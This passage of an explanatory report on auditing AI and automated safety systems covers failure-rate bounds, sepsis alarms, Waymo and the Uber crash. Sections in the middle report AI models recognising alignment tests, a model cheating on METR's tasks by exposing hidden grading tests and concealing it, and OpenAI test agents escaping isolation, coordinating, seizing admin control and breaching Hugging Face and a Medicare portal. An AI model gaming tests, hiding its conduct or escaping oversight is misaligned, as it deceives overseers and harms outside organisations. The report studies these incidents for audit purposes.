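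These calculations assume that nothing is known about the car's safety before its first mile. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 post on a mailing list for safety engineers, a researcher objects that nobody would develop a vehicle that way. Developers take many precautions and already have some grounds for confidence, so the useful question is how much confidence the driving adds. The objection is fair and also applies to chatbots. Accepting it means relying more on the earlier evidence, however, so an auditor has to check that evidence too. The same researcher observes that people still claim great safety on far too little evidence, and the simple bound is a quick way to identify such claims.

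### Small error rates and large populations

The number of people affected depends on how widely an organisation uses a system. Jatho and colleagues imagine police running face recognition on about 5.4 million adults in New York City. At 99.9% accuracy, the software would misidentify about 5,400 of them.

An auditor should estimate errors using the actual number of searches instead of the city's population, because police do not search for everyone. Jatho and colleagues report that one FBI photo system received nearly 9,000 search requests a month between December 2017 and April 2019. If one search in 1,000 produced a wrong identification, about nine people a month would be wrongly identified. Whether they face arrest depends on what investigators do with a match, which accuracy figures do not measure.

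A claim of "over 99% accuracy for every group" can also hide a large disparity. Software that is 99.9% accurate for one group and 99.1% accurate for another satisfies the claim, but makes nine times as many errors per search on the second group.

### Repeated trials and unfamiliar conditions

The 3/n bound assumes independent trials, but trials in tests of AI systems often aren't independent. Suppose the chatbot's developer writes 30 scenarios and words each one in 100 ways to get 3,000 trials. If the wording makes no difference to whether the model succeeds, the developer has only 30 independent trials, and the bound rises from 0.1% to almost 10%.

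Bean and colleagues' simulated patients came close to this extreme. The researchers ran each of the 30 combinations of model and scenario ten times. In 26 combinations, the simulated patients chose the right response either every time or never. The 300 conversations therefore gave little more information about these choices than 30 would have.

Most cases fall in between. Survey statisticians estimate the effective number of trials as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where n is the total number of trials, m is the number per scenario, and ρ is the correlation between trials in the same scenario. With 100 wordings per scenario and a correlation of only 0.1, the 3,000 trials are equivalent to about 275 independent ones, and the bound on the failure rate is roughly 1%. Without failures to compare, the auditor can't estimate ρ from the results and has to ask how the developer generated the trials.

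The bound also applies only to conditions like those in the test. If 2,970 of the 3,000 conversations were in English and 30 were in Spanish, all without a failure, the failure rate for Spanish speakers could still be almost 10%. If Spanish speakers account for 200,000 of the million daily uses, they could experience about 19,000 failures a day, even though the overall bound was 1,000. A claim about every group requires enough trials in each.

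Conditions also change when a company updates the system. A car's miles with last year's software count fully towards this year's claim only if nothing relevant has changed. Jatho and colleagues add that widely used systems reach populations unlike those on which developers tested them, which is one reason to keep monitoring after release.

### Models that behave differently when tested

Unlike brakes, a language model can detect signs that it is being tested, and its behaviour may change as a result. One form of this is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately scores below its ability.

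The evaluator Apollo tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for sandbagging in a situation where high scores might lead the company to remove the model's knowledge or block its release. The model still answered correctly nearly every time. But in 52% of these samples, its written reasoning contained at least moderate signs that it recognised a test of its alignment, compared with none in the control samples. OpenAI recommends reporting both results. The correct answers suggest that the model did not sandbag in this test, but they don't show what it would do in a situation it believed was real.

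If a model misbehaves only when it finds no sign of a test, even a million tests without misbehaviour leave the rate in real use unknown. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, encountered a related difficulty with GPT-5.6 Sol, which showed some fairly obvious bad behaviour, including cheating and concealing what it had done. METR found this somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a later model misbehaved much less often, METR might become more worried, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR says evaluators cannot resolve this with traditional tests before release, because they would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

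### A score that depends on how testers treat cheating

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, estimates how long a person would need for tasks that a model can complete half the time. When METR began measuring GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on a standard set of software tasks, it detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that exposed the secret tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

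The result depended on what METR did with these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | METR gives none |

None of the three treatments is clearly right. Counting a cheat as a failure penalises a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it never did. Leaving these attempts out removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which matter most for a high estimate. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It instead based its conclusion that the model was not far ahead of its rivals on other scores that OpenAI had supplied and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

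A similar problem affected METR's estimate for the earlier GPT-5.4. According to OpenAI, it fell from about 13 hours to about six after people reviewed the successes and disqualified those that came from cheating.

The rule for scoring cheating should depend on the claim being assessed, because a single time horizon cannot serve every purpose. A manager who wants to know how much programming the model can do honestly should count cheating as failure. For an auditor concerned that a coding agent will get around its restrictions, the cheating is the most useful finding in METR's report, and the auditor should ask for each case rather than an average.

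OpenAI also had the right to review METR's report before publication. METR says that it changed no conclusions because of this review. It also says that readers should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight, since OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information.

### What an evaluation report should contain

Evaluation reports that followed OpenAI's proposals would give auditors much of the information they need to interpret results like these. The table applies the proposals to the symptom chatbot.

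| Item | What the report should state | Example for the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Whether the test estimates a capability, checks safeguards or compares systems | The model can recognise ten common illnesses |
| Content | What skills or failures the tasks cover | Written scenarios, with no rare diseases |
| System | Model, settings, tools, harness and safeguards | The public version, with web search on |
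| Budget | Attempts, time, tokens and cost | One conversation of up to 20 messages |
| Elicitation | How testers drew out the result, and how closely this matches the broader claim | Doctors wrote the messages, although patients will use the product |
| Validity checks | How testers looked for cheating, refusals, sandbagging, leaked answers and faulty tasks, and how these affected the score | Reviewers read 200 conversations and removed two faulty scenarios |

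OpenAI has an interest in how outsiders test its models, and it asks evaluators to run at least a baseline test with Codex, its own coding software. This makes sense if customers will use the same software, but evaluators should be free to use other software too. The proposals also leave out tests of whether a model tends to pursue aims its developer did not intend, which OpenAI says need more work.

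To help an auditor who starts from hazards, the report should also name the hazard and the criterion, preferably one the testers chose before they saw any results. It should state how many independent scenarios the trials came from. It should also disclose who could alter or block publication, as METR's does.

Both user trials publicly registered their plans before they began, which makes later changes visible. Hong and colleagues lowered the pass mark for one task after their trial had ended, because they could not supply participants with enough material to reach the original mark. They made the change before they knew which participants had used a model, and they disclosed it, so readers can judge whether it matters.

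### Where model tests work best

A test record with no failures can only put an upper bound on a system's estimated failure rate, but one success can prove that a model has a capability. If a model breaks into a well-protected test network once, the developer knows that it can, even if all its other attempts failed. The success rate still matters because it affects the cost of an attack. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 independent attempts, which an attacker with a cheap model can afford. OpenAI therefore suggests reporting the expected cost per success alongside the success rate.

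Model tests are also the best way to detect a change in the model, provided everything else stays the same. When METR expanded its tasks and moved to new testing software, it announced the change and tested models again, so that readers would not mistake the effect of the new method for progress. A hospital could check for changes by running the same private set of cases before and after every software update.

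The other main strength of these tests is that they help explain why a system fails. If Bean and colleagues had tested only people, they would have known that chatbot users did badly, but not whether the models lacked medical knowledge or the conversations went wrong. Because the models did well alone, a developer knows to work on the questions a chatbot asks and how it presents its suggestions. More medical training would probably help less. After making those changes, the developer can use simulated patients to catch obvious faults, but will need another trial with people to learn whether they now seek care in time.

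## Evidence from systems in use and from accident investigations

A trial with patients lasts weeks or months, and the people in it know that someone is watching. Once a hospital puts an alarm into permanent use, its staff produce evidence every day by using the alarm or working around it. An auditor can look for that evidence in the operating records. If nobody kept good records, or nobody read them, the evidence may emerge only after an accident.

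### What operating records contain

An override log shows when people rejected or ignored a system's output. Nurses who dismiss most sepsis alerts may be right to do so, or they may be too busy to look at them. An override rate near zero isn't reassuring either, because doctors who accept every recommendation may have stopped checking.

A near-miss report describes an event that could have ended in a loss. For instance, a nurse mutes an alert and discovers two hours later, on a routine round, that the patient is seriously ill but still treatable. Near misses are much more common than deaths, so a ward can learn from them sooner if nurses report them. Complaints can reveal harm that the operator never thought to record. For example, if a doctor drops a patient because of a risk score, the scoring software's error log will not show it.

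A change log lists each change to the system, its date and who approved it. It should cover changes to staffing and alert thresholds as well as software. If dismissed alerts double in the week after an update, the auditor can start by examining that update.

Totals from these records are easy to misread. A ward that files twice as many near-miss reports after a training session may be no more dangerous than before.

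### From an assumption to an action

A safety performance indicator is a quantity measured in operation to check whether an assumption behind a safety claim still holds. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has promoted the idea for self-driving cars. The number of alerts per week becomes a safety performance indicator only when someone connects it to an assumption and sets a limit.

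For the sepsis alarm, one assumption could be that nurses on the night shift assess at least 90% of flagged patients within an hour. The indicator is the share they actually assess in that time. Suppose that the shift gets 100 alerts a week. Some weeks will fall below 90 by chance, so the hospital sets the limit at 84. If the true share is still 90%, the count will fall below 84 in only about one week in 50. If it has dropped to 75%, the count will fall below 84 in about 49 weeks out of 50. (This treats the alerts as independent. One chaotic night could spoil a whole week, so the hospital might check each night separately as well.)

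The hospital also has to decide in advance who acts and how. When the count falls below 84, the senior nurse reviews 20 of the missed alerts within two days. If most were false, the model team changes the threshold or sends the alerts to someone else. If one nurse was covering two wards, the hospital adds staff. After a second week below 84, the hospital stops relying on the alarm and has nurses check every patient on a schedule until the problem is fixed. An auditor can list the weeks below 84 and ask what happened after each.

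Staff who know the target may click "assessed" without seeing the patient. The indicator also leaves out patients with sepsis whom the alarm never flagged. The hospital should therefore also measure the time from the first signs of sepsis to antibiotics for every patient.

### Epic's sepsis model in hospital records

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) compared scores from the first version of Epic's sepsis model with the records of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019. The study found an AUC of 0.63, while Epic had reported values of 0.76 to 0.83.

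At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 6,971 hospital stays, of which only 843 involved sepsis. It missed another 1,709 sepsis cases. The treatment records also helped show whether the model identified sepsis cases that staff had missed. It flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. Staff would have had to respond to about 38 flagged patients to find each of these 183.

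Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model to local patients. But the nurses' complaints had led Michigan to pause the alerts before the study appeared.

In 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled its sepsis prediction model. Epic changed its definition of when sepsis begins and advised hospitals to train the model on their own data. It also stopped using doctors' antibiotic orders as a predictor. These orders show that a doctor already suspects sepsis. Kamran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested the earlier version using only scores from before clinicians had acted on a suspicion of sepsis, and found that it performed about as well as chance.

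Even so, the early version may have helped patients at one hospital. Tarabichi and colleagues (2022, *Critical Care Medicine*) randomly assigned 598 emergency patients in Cleveland to care with or without the alert, which went to pharmacists as well as doctors. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alert and 3.0 hours without it. The trial covered only one hospital, but it measured how quickly patients were treated, which the alert is meant to improve. The result suggests that who receives an alert can matter as much as the model's score.

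The newer version had an AUC of 0.86 in Boston, much higher than the earlier version's 0.63. The redesign may explain only part of the difference, because the two studies used different hospitals and methods.

### Waymo's crash comparisons

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025) compares Waymo's crash rate up to January 2025 with a rate calculated for human drivers in the same cities on similar roads. Waymo's rate is the number of crashes in reports that federal rules require companies to file, divided by the miles its cars drove without a human driver.

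Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer intersection crashes in which an airbag inflated (76% to 98%). Crashes with a suspected serious injury were 85% less frequent overall, but there were so few that this estimate is much less precise. There was too little data to tell whether the cars cause fewer deaths, since that would take about 275 million miles even if the cars caused none. Waymo has since extended the comparison on its website to more than 127 million miles and reports similar reductions.

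The researchers work for Waymo, which also supplied the mileage. Outsiders can check the crash reports, but they can't easily check the miles. A study led by the insurer Swiss Re (Di Lillo et al., 2024) offers a partial check because it used liability claims instead of crash reports, though Waymo employees were among its co-authors. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. The reductions were almost as large in a comparison with drivers of recent car models, so old cars without modern safety equipment do not explain the result.

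The US road safety regulator estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported to police, so Kusano and colleagues raised the human rate for injury crashes to allow for this. The correction makes Waymo look better but doesn't change the conclusion. An 80% reduction with the correction would still be about 71% without it.

Crash rates can also miss a hazard that has not yet hurt anyone. In late 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported at least 19 occasions when Waymo cars illegally passed stopped school buses, some after a software update meant to fix the problem. Waymo then recalled the software. No child had been hurt, so these events would not have appeared in the injury statistics. An auditor who started from the hazard of a child crossing in front of a bus would have asked the school district about complaints.

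### How a system-theoretic investigation works

Leveson's method for investigating accidents, CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory), applies the ideas behind STPA to a loss that has already happened. Investigators first define the loss, the hazard and the safety constraint that people or machines violated. They list the events in order, but only to raise questions. For example, if a car failed to brake, they ask what should have made it brake and who relied on that.

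They then draw the control structure as it was at the time and examine each controller, from the software up to the regulator. They ask what each one did or failed to do, and why this seemed reasonable. Dobbe's four conditions can guide these questions. A controller must have the right goal, the ability to act, feedback about what is happening, and an accurate picture of the process it controls.

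Next, the investigators look for problems that affect several controllers, such as poor communication, a weak safety culture or gradual changes that nobody reviewed. Finally, they make recommendations, name the people responsible for carrying them out, and set out how to check whether the recommendations worked.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with one employee at the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, published its investigation in 2019 as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

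The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object in turn. Each time it changed the category, it discarded her earlier movements, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It detected an emergency with 1.2 seconds left, then delayed its response for one second because its designers had built in a pause in case of false alarms. The operator had been looking at her phone and looked up about a second before the crash.

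A chain of events would probably lead an investigator to the phone. The table rearranges the NTSB's findings by controller, as CAST would.

| Controller | What went wrong | Why it may have seemed reasonable | What could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving software | It never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian and did not brake in time | Its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and they expected the operator to handle emergencies | Tests with such pedestrians; keeping the car maker's own emergency brake active |
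| Operator | She was not watching the road | She sat alone through long, uneventful drives in a car that usually coped | A second operator; a warning when she looked away |
| Uber's managers | They had cut the crew from two to one and rarely reviewed the videos of operators | Uber regarded the second person as a recorder of data, not a safety measure | A risk assessment before the change; regular checks of the videos |
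| State of Arizona | It let companies test without reviewing their safety plans | It wanted to attract developers | An application and a safety plan before testing |

The NTSB, which did not use CAST, named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. As contributing factors, it listed Uber's failures in risk assessment and supervision, Arizona's weak oversight, and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did. The facts are the same in both accounts, but ranking the causes can affect who takes the blame. Prosecutors charged only the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The NTSB went further in its recommendations than in its statement of cause, recommending that Uber complete a safety management system with the four parts the FAA requires of airlines.

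Uber had also received a warning. According to The Information, a technology news site, a manager named Robbie Miller emailed executives five days before the crash to say that the test cars were routinely in accidents and that some operators seemed poorly trained. Five days left little time to act, but an auditor could have asked why such a warning had to come from one manager.

### The Hugging Face incident

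In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models worked as agents in an isolated environment, without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products. Some of them got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI announced five days later that its own models had done it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

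OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, describes several earlier signs:

- Around 26 May, an internal team noticed agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a security alert led responders to a test in which agents were doing this again. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.
- On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked an internal service offline. Responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it, and rebuilt the service.
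- On 7 July, the tests resumed. The attack on Hugging Face's systems took place from 11 to 13 July.
- On 19 July, another alert prompted the investigation that connected OpenAI's agents to the attack.

Dobbe's four conditions help show what was missing. OpenAI had feedback, because its tools raised alerts and its staff investigated them. But in early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know how significant the agents' messages were. Without that knowledge, a leader could reasonably treat the problem as a software weakness that engineers had repaired and allow the tests to continue, even though the repair did not address the agents' tendency to cooperate in unapproved ways.

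It also seems to have been unclear who could act and when. OpenAI now promises to define which behaviour requires escalation and who decides to pause a test, isolate a system or restart work. Carlucci and colleagues had found the same gap in AI companies' published safety frameworks.

Another control could have been to remove impossible tasks before the tests began. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that between 30% and 40% of the test's targets may have been impossible to break into in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, which led them to one another. Removing those tasks would have given many of the agents much less reason to leave the environment, though it would not have made the environment secure.

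OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of agents' written reasoning. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is encouraging, but it is a check against one past event whose outcome was already known. It also doesn't show how many false alerts the system would raise in an ordinary week, and staff who receive many may start to behave like the nurses with the sepsis alarm. An auditor should ask for the detection and false-alert figures, and for the number of tests staff have paused.

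### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. They planned two days on site but spent six, over three visits. They reviewed more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, along with about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

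The team learned more from the extra visits. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts that it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. An inquiry that ended after two days would have relied on these alone. On the third visit, the team received a set chosen to include nearly every agent that had used the message board. Until then, the team had mistaken the name of one of the main agents for a phase of a project.

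The agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies. METR also could not run the main model, which OpenAI had withdrawn from use. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, but METR says the report notes any removal that was important to the conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in computing credits for the work.

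METR had agreed not to assess why the warnings in May and June did not stop the tests, and nobody outside OpenAI has published an examination of that question. OpenAI concentrated on technical lessons and said it was still reviewing its procedures. An investigator using CAST would focus mainly on those procedures.

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the team had AI agents read most of them and checked only samples by hand. These agents missed a large amount of data for one draft chart and invented differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading, which may have made its conduct look more innocent. The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR found no sign that they lied but doubts it would have noticed if they had.

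The team could check some findings without trusting the AI. They traced 100 randomly chosen messages back to the agents that wrote them and concluded that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the relevant activity. Findings about how many agents took part therefore deserve more confidence than findings about why. METR thinks the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test would score them, whereas OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find the answers.

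The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Mother Jones criticised the short visits and the reliance on AI analysis, and raised similar doubts about the access OpenAI has promised the outside assessors it appointed in November. More time would have helped, but three people could not have read everything even in six months. Future investigators will probably need AI to search the records, and should at least use a model that had no part in the incident.

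### The Medicare portal

After the July attack, OpenAI searched its older records for similar behaviour. It found that on 19 June, Australian time, an agent researching public spending on medicine had gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. OpenAI says it found no evidence of access to patient records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and messages that a minister released to parliament.

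| Stage | Date | Time since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | 19 June | |
| OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | By 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 10 September | At least 29 days |
| The agency's security staff notice the email | 11 September | Almost 36 hours |
| The agency confirms the weakness | 15 September | Four days |
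| The Prime Minister's office hears of it | About 19 September | Four days |

The delays have different causes and need different remedies. Better monitoring might have shortened the first, when OpenAI did not know about the incident. The second began after OpenAI knew, and the company explained that it was "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The email then went to an inbox for tips from the public, and the Australian agency took more than a week to inform senior officials.

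Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in October. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he said that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter to discuss with technical counterparts. OpenAI now plans to notify affected organisations before it fully understands an incident, and had recently told the state of New South Wales about another incident within 48 hours. Response time could become a safety performance indicator, with separate limits for the time to discovery and the time to notification, because a limit on notification alone would reward a company that discovers its incidents late.

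### Hindsight, missing reports and missing denominators

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and the company's testing practices. He alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026) and that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has ruled on the claims.

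OpenAI attributes the behaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", including the impossible tasks. If at least 30% of the targets were impossible, such tasks were not rare. But the attorney general's word "foreseeable" also calls for caution, because people who know the outcome can easily pick out the warnings and forget everything else that was happening. Dobbe warns that investigators with this hindsight bias ask what an operator did wrong instead of what made sense in the circumstances.

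One safeguard against hindsight is to rely on records from before the accident. Uber's managers could have known from such records that a lone operator might stop paying attention while the car drove itself. A Tesla on Autopilot had crashed in Florida in 2016, killing the driver, and the NTSB concluded in 2017 that the system's design had allowed him to disengage for too long.

OpenAI's alerts from May and June are also evidence from the time, and the company concedes that some of them could have led to an earlier response. But to judge the on-call staff fairly, an investigator needs to know how many similar alerts they handled that month and how many turned out to be harmless. The decision to let the test continue looks poor if this was the only alert, but if there were 200, the staff may have been overwhelmed, and the investigator should ask who designed the alerts.

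Under-reporting affects every count of incidents. Australia's systems failed to detect the breach of the Medicare portal, and the government learned of it because OpenAI searched its own records and sent an email. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no breaches of Australian government sites. A company that had done no such review could also truthfully report that it knew of no breaches.

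Bonta called the attack one of "80 known incidents". IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) traces that figure to OpenAI, which, according to the complaint, told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. If a company's disclosures become the basis of a lawsuit, its competitors may decide to look less hard for incidents of their own. METR faced a milder form of this pressure and admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders had influenced some of its drafting decisions. Kwon told the Australian hearing that OpenAI would support mandatory disclosure, but such a rule would do little unless it also required companies to look for incidents.

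Even a complete count of incidents is hard to interpret without knowing how many runs could have produced one. Information Age reports that OpenAI's review covered "billions" of training and evaluation runs. Eighty incidents in one billion runs would be one in 12.5 million, but that rate could be misleading because many of those runs may have had no tools or no route to an outside system, and a single incident can involve hundreds of runs. The risk also depends on the setting. In later tests, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT. An average over all settings would therefore understate the danger in the research environment, where the attack began.

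The share of agents that took part in the July attack also depends on the denominator. About 700 took part, which is 58% of the roughly 1,200 that used the message board but less than 4% of all the agents in the experiments, if "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000. Neither percentage is a good estimate of how often an agent would attack someone in another test. These agents recruited one another, so the 700 are statistically closer to a single event than to 700 independent ones, and the next test could produce no attackers or several thousand.

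## How an assurance case joins evidence to a safety claim

An auditor who has followed an alarm from its hazard analysis into daily use has a control diagram, some test scores, months of override logs and perhaps an accident report. Different people wrote these documents, often about different versions of the software. The hospital's managers still want to know whether the alarm is safe enough to keep using. An assurance case connects these documents to an answer, and engineers call it a safety case when the claim is about safety. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Carmakers, health services and the people responsible for high-rise buildings have since adopted it.

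### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "a clinician examines every flagged infant within an hour". Evidence is a record that helps show whether the claim is true, such as a log of response times. The argument is the reasoning for why the log is a good reason to believe the claim, for example that the log covers nights and weekends and that the clock starts when the alert sounds rather than when a nurse opens it.

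Authors often skip the argument because it seems obvious. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published framework for AI safety cases that supports the claim "this system poses no risk of novel cyberattack" with evidence but no argument. Test results alone don't establish why a new kind of attack would have shown up in them.

Many engineers draw the case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. A rectangle holds a claim, called a goal. A parallelogram holds a strategy, which is a way of splitting a goal into smaller ones, and a circle refers to a piece of evidence. Rounded boxes hold context, such as the meaning of a term or the conditions of use. A small diamond under a goal means nobody has supported it yet, so an auditor who receives a diagram of 200 boxes can start with those goals.

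### An alarm for preterm infants

The Dutch alarm that Rismani and colleagues analysed warns of late-onset sepsis, which preterm infants can develop once they are a few days old. The team listed four losses: an infant's death or injury, wasted time, damage to the reputation of the doctor in charge, and a breach of the patient's privacy. In one of their scenarios, a doctor doesn't understand why the alarm has sounded and orders the wrong laboratory test. Their analysis is a good start for an assurance case, though they did not write one. The case that follows is an illustration, and its ward, figures and dates are invented.

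The top goal is that the alarm is acceptably safe as an extra warning of late-onset sepsis on this ward. Rounded boxes beside it give the setting. The alarm runs version 2.1 of the software and covers infants born before 32 weeks who are more than three days old, and doctors decide on all tests and treatment. Another box defines "acceptably safe", because readers who agree on the facts could otherwise disagree about whether the alarm meets the goal. The term means that late examinations are no more common than before the ward had the alarm.

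The case deals with one hazard, that an infant with developing sepsis goes without a clinical examination. The strategy is to follow the steps from the first signs of infection to the examination, which gives four smaller goals:

- The model flags at least 70% of the infants who develop sepsis, and does so before a doctor suspects it. In a year-long silent run on the ward, it flagged 34 of 40. That is 85%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 94%, so the goal is set at the bottom of that range.
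- A clinician examines at least 90% of flagged infants within an hour. In a six-week trial that included nights and weekends, staff did so after 191 of 200 alerts.
- Doctors know what an alert means. In a drill, the ward's doctors explained sample alerts and chose the next test, and a specialist from another hospital marked their choices.
- Maintenance keeps the alarm in the state in which the team tested it. The evidence is a log of every change, plus a monthly drill in which the hospital's database manager cuts off the alarm's data and times how long staff take to notice.

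A defeater is a reason to doubt part of an assurance case. Suppose a reviewer finds that one of the model's inputs is the time since the infant's last blood test. Like the antibiotic orders in Epic's early model, this input may only reveal that a doctor already suspects sepsis. The developers drop it, retrain the model as version 2.2 and run it on the same year of records. The new version flags 31 of the 40 infants, with a plausible range of 62% to 89%, and the author has to lower the goal from 70% to 60%.

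Another reviewer accepts all four goals but doubts that they are enough to establish the top one. The new version misses nine of the 40 infants. If nurses take the alarm's silence as a sign that an infant is well and delay their routine checks, those nine could wait longer for a doctor than they would have without any alarm, even if the ward meets all four goals. Further testing of the model would not have revealed this gap in the argument. To close it, the author adds a fifth goal, that nurses check unflagged infants as often as before, and compares nursing charts from before and during the trial.

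### The evidence register

An assurance case records the ward's reasons for believing the alarm is safe, but it is a poor place to track names and dates. The ward can keep those in a register with one row for each safety constraint. In the register below, "missed sepsis" is short for the hazard above, and "needless treatment" means blood tests or antibiotics for an infant who doesn't need them.

| Constraint | Hazard | Control | Owner | Evidence | Configuration and date | Independent check | What makes the evidence stale |
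|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model must flag at least 60% of infants with sepsis before a doctor suspects it | Missed sepsis | Alert threshold tuned to local patients | Vendor's model lead | One year of ward records: 31 of 40 flagged | Version 2.2, July 2026 | University statistician repeats the analysis | A new model, threshold or mix of infants |
| No input may reveal a doctor's suspicion | Missed sepsis | Approved list of inputs | Data processing lead | Design record with the source of each input and the reason for it | Version 2.2, July 2026 | Specialist from another hospital reviews the list | A new input or new hospital records software |
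| A clinician must examine a flagged infant within an hour | Missed sepsis | Alert goes to the nurse, then to a doctor after 20 minutes | Senior nurse | Six-week trial: 191 of 200 alerts | Version 2.1, May 2026 | Patient safety office compares 50 alerts with the notes | A new version, rota or alert route, or a weekly count below its limit |
| Nurses must check unflagged infants as often as before | Missed sepsis | Fixed times on the nursing chart | Senior nurse | Charts from before and during the trial | Version 2.1, May 2026 | Nurse from another ward makes unannounced night visits | A new rota or chart, or a rise in late checks |
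| Staff must notice lost data within 15 minutes | Missed sepsis | "No data" signal and a return to manual checks | Database manager | Monthly drills | Version 2.2, September 2026 | Internal auditor attends a drill | New monitors or network, or a late drill |
| Doctors must know what an alert means | Needless treatment; missed sepsis | Training before a doctor's first shift | Head of the ward | Drill with sample alerts | Version 2.1, May 2026 | Specialist from another hospital marks the answers | New doctors or a change in the alert's wording |
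| No version may go live without the medical director's approval | Both | A right to refuse or suspend | Medical director | Minutes with objections and known gaps | Version 2.2, August 2026 | Internal auditor compares the minutes with the change log | A new version or a new director |

An auditor needs both the list of inputs, a design record that shows what the developers chose, and the minutes, a governance record that shows who accepted the consequences. Minutes that contain only the word "approved" are of little use, because the auditor wants to know which objections people raised and whether the director knew about the nine missed infants before signing.

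An auditor could find a fault in this register without visiting the ward, because it shows that the ward now runs version 2.2 but the response trial in May used version 2.1. If the new version sends twice as many alerts, the trial's 191 prompt examinations are weak evidence that examinations are still prompt. Someone should compare the number of alerts under the two versions and repeat the trial if the number has risen. The doctors' drill also predates the new version, but it needs repeating only if the alert now looks different or new doctors have joined.

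Some changes are never entered in a register because the owner doesn't hear about them. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that many AI applications run on a large language model that another company maintains and can update without notice. Engineers traditionally certify one configuration and freeze it, but an operator can't freeze a model that another company maintains. The operator could negotiate a contract that requires notice of model changes, and run its own fixed test cases every week in case the notice doesn't come.

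### How doubt accumulates

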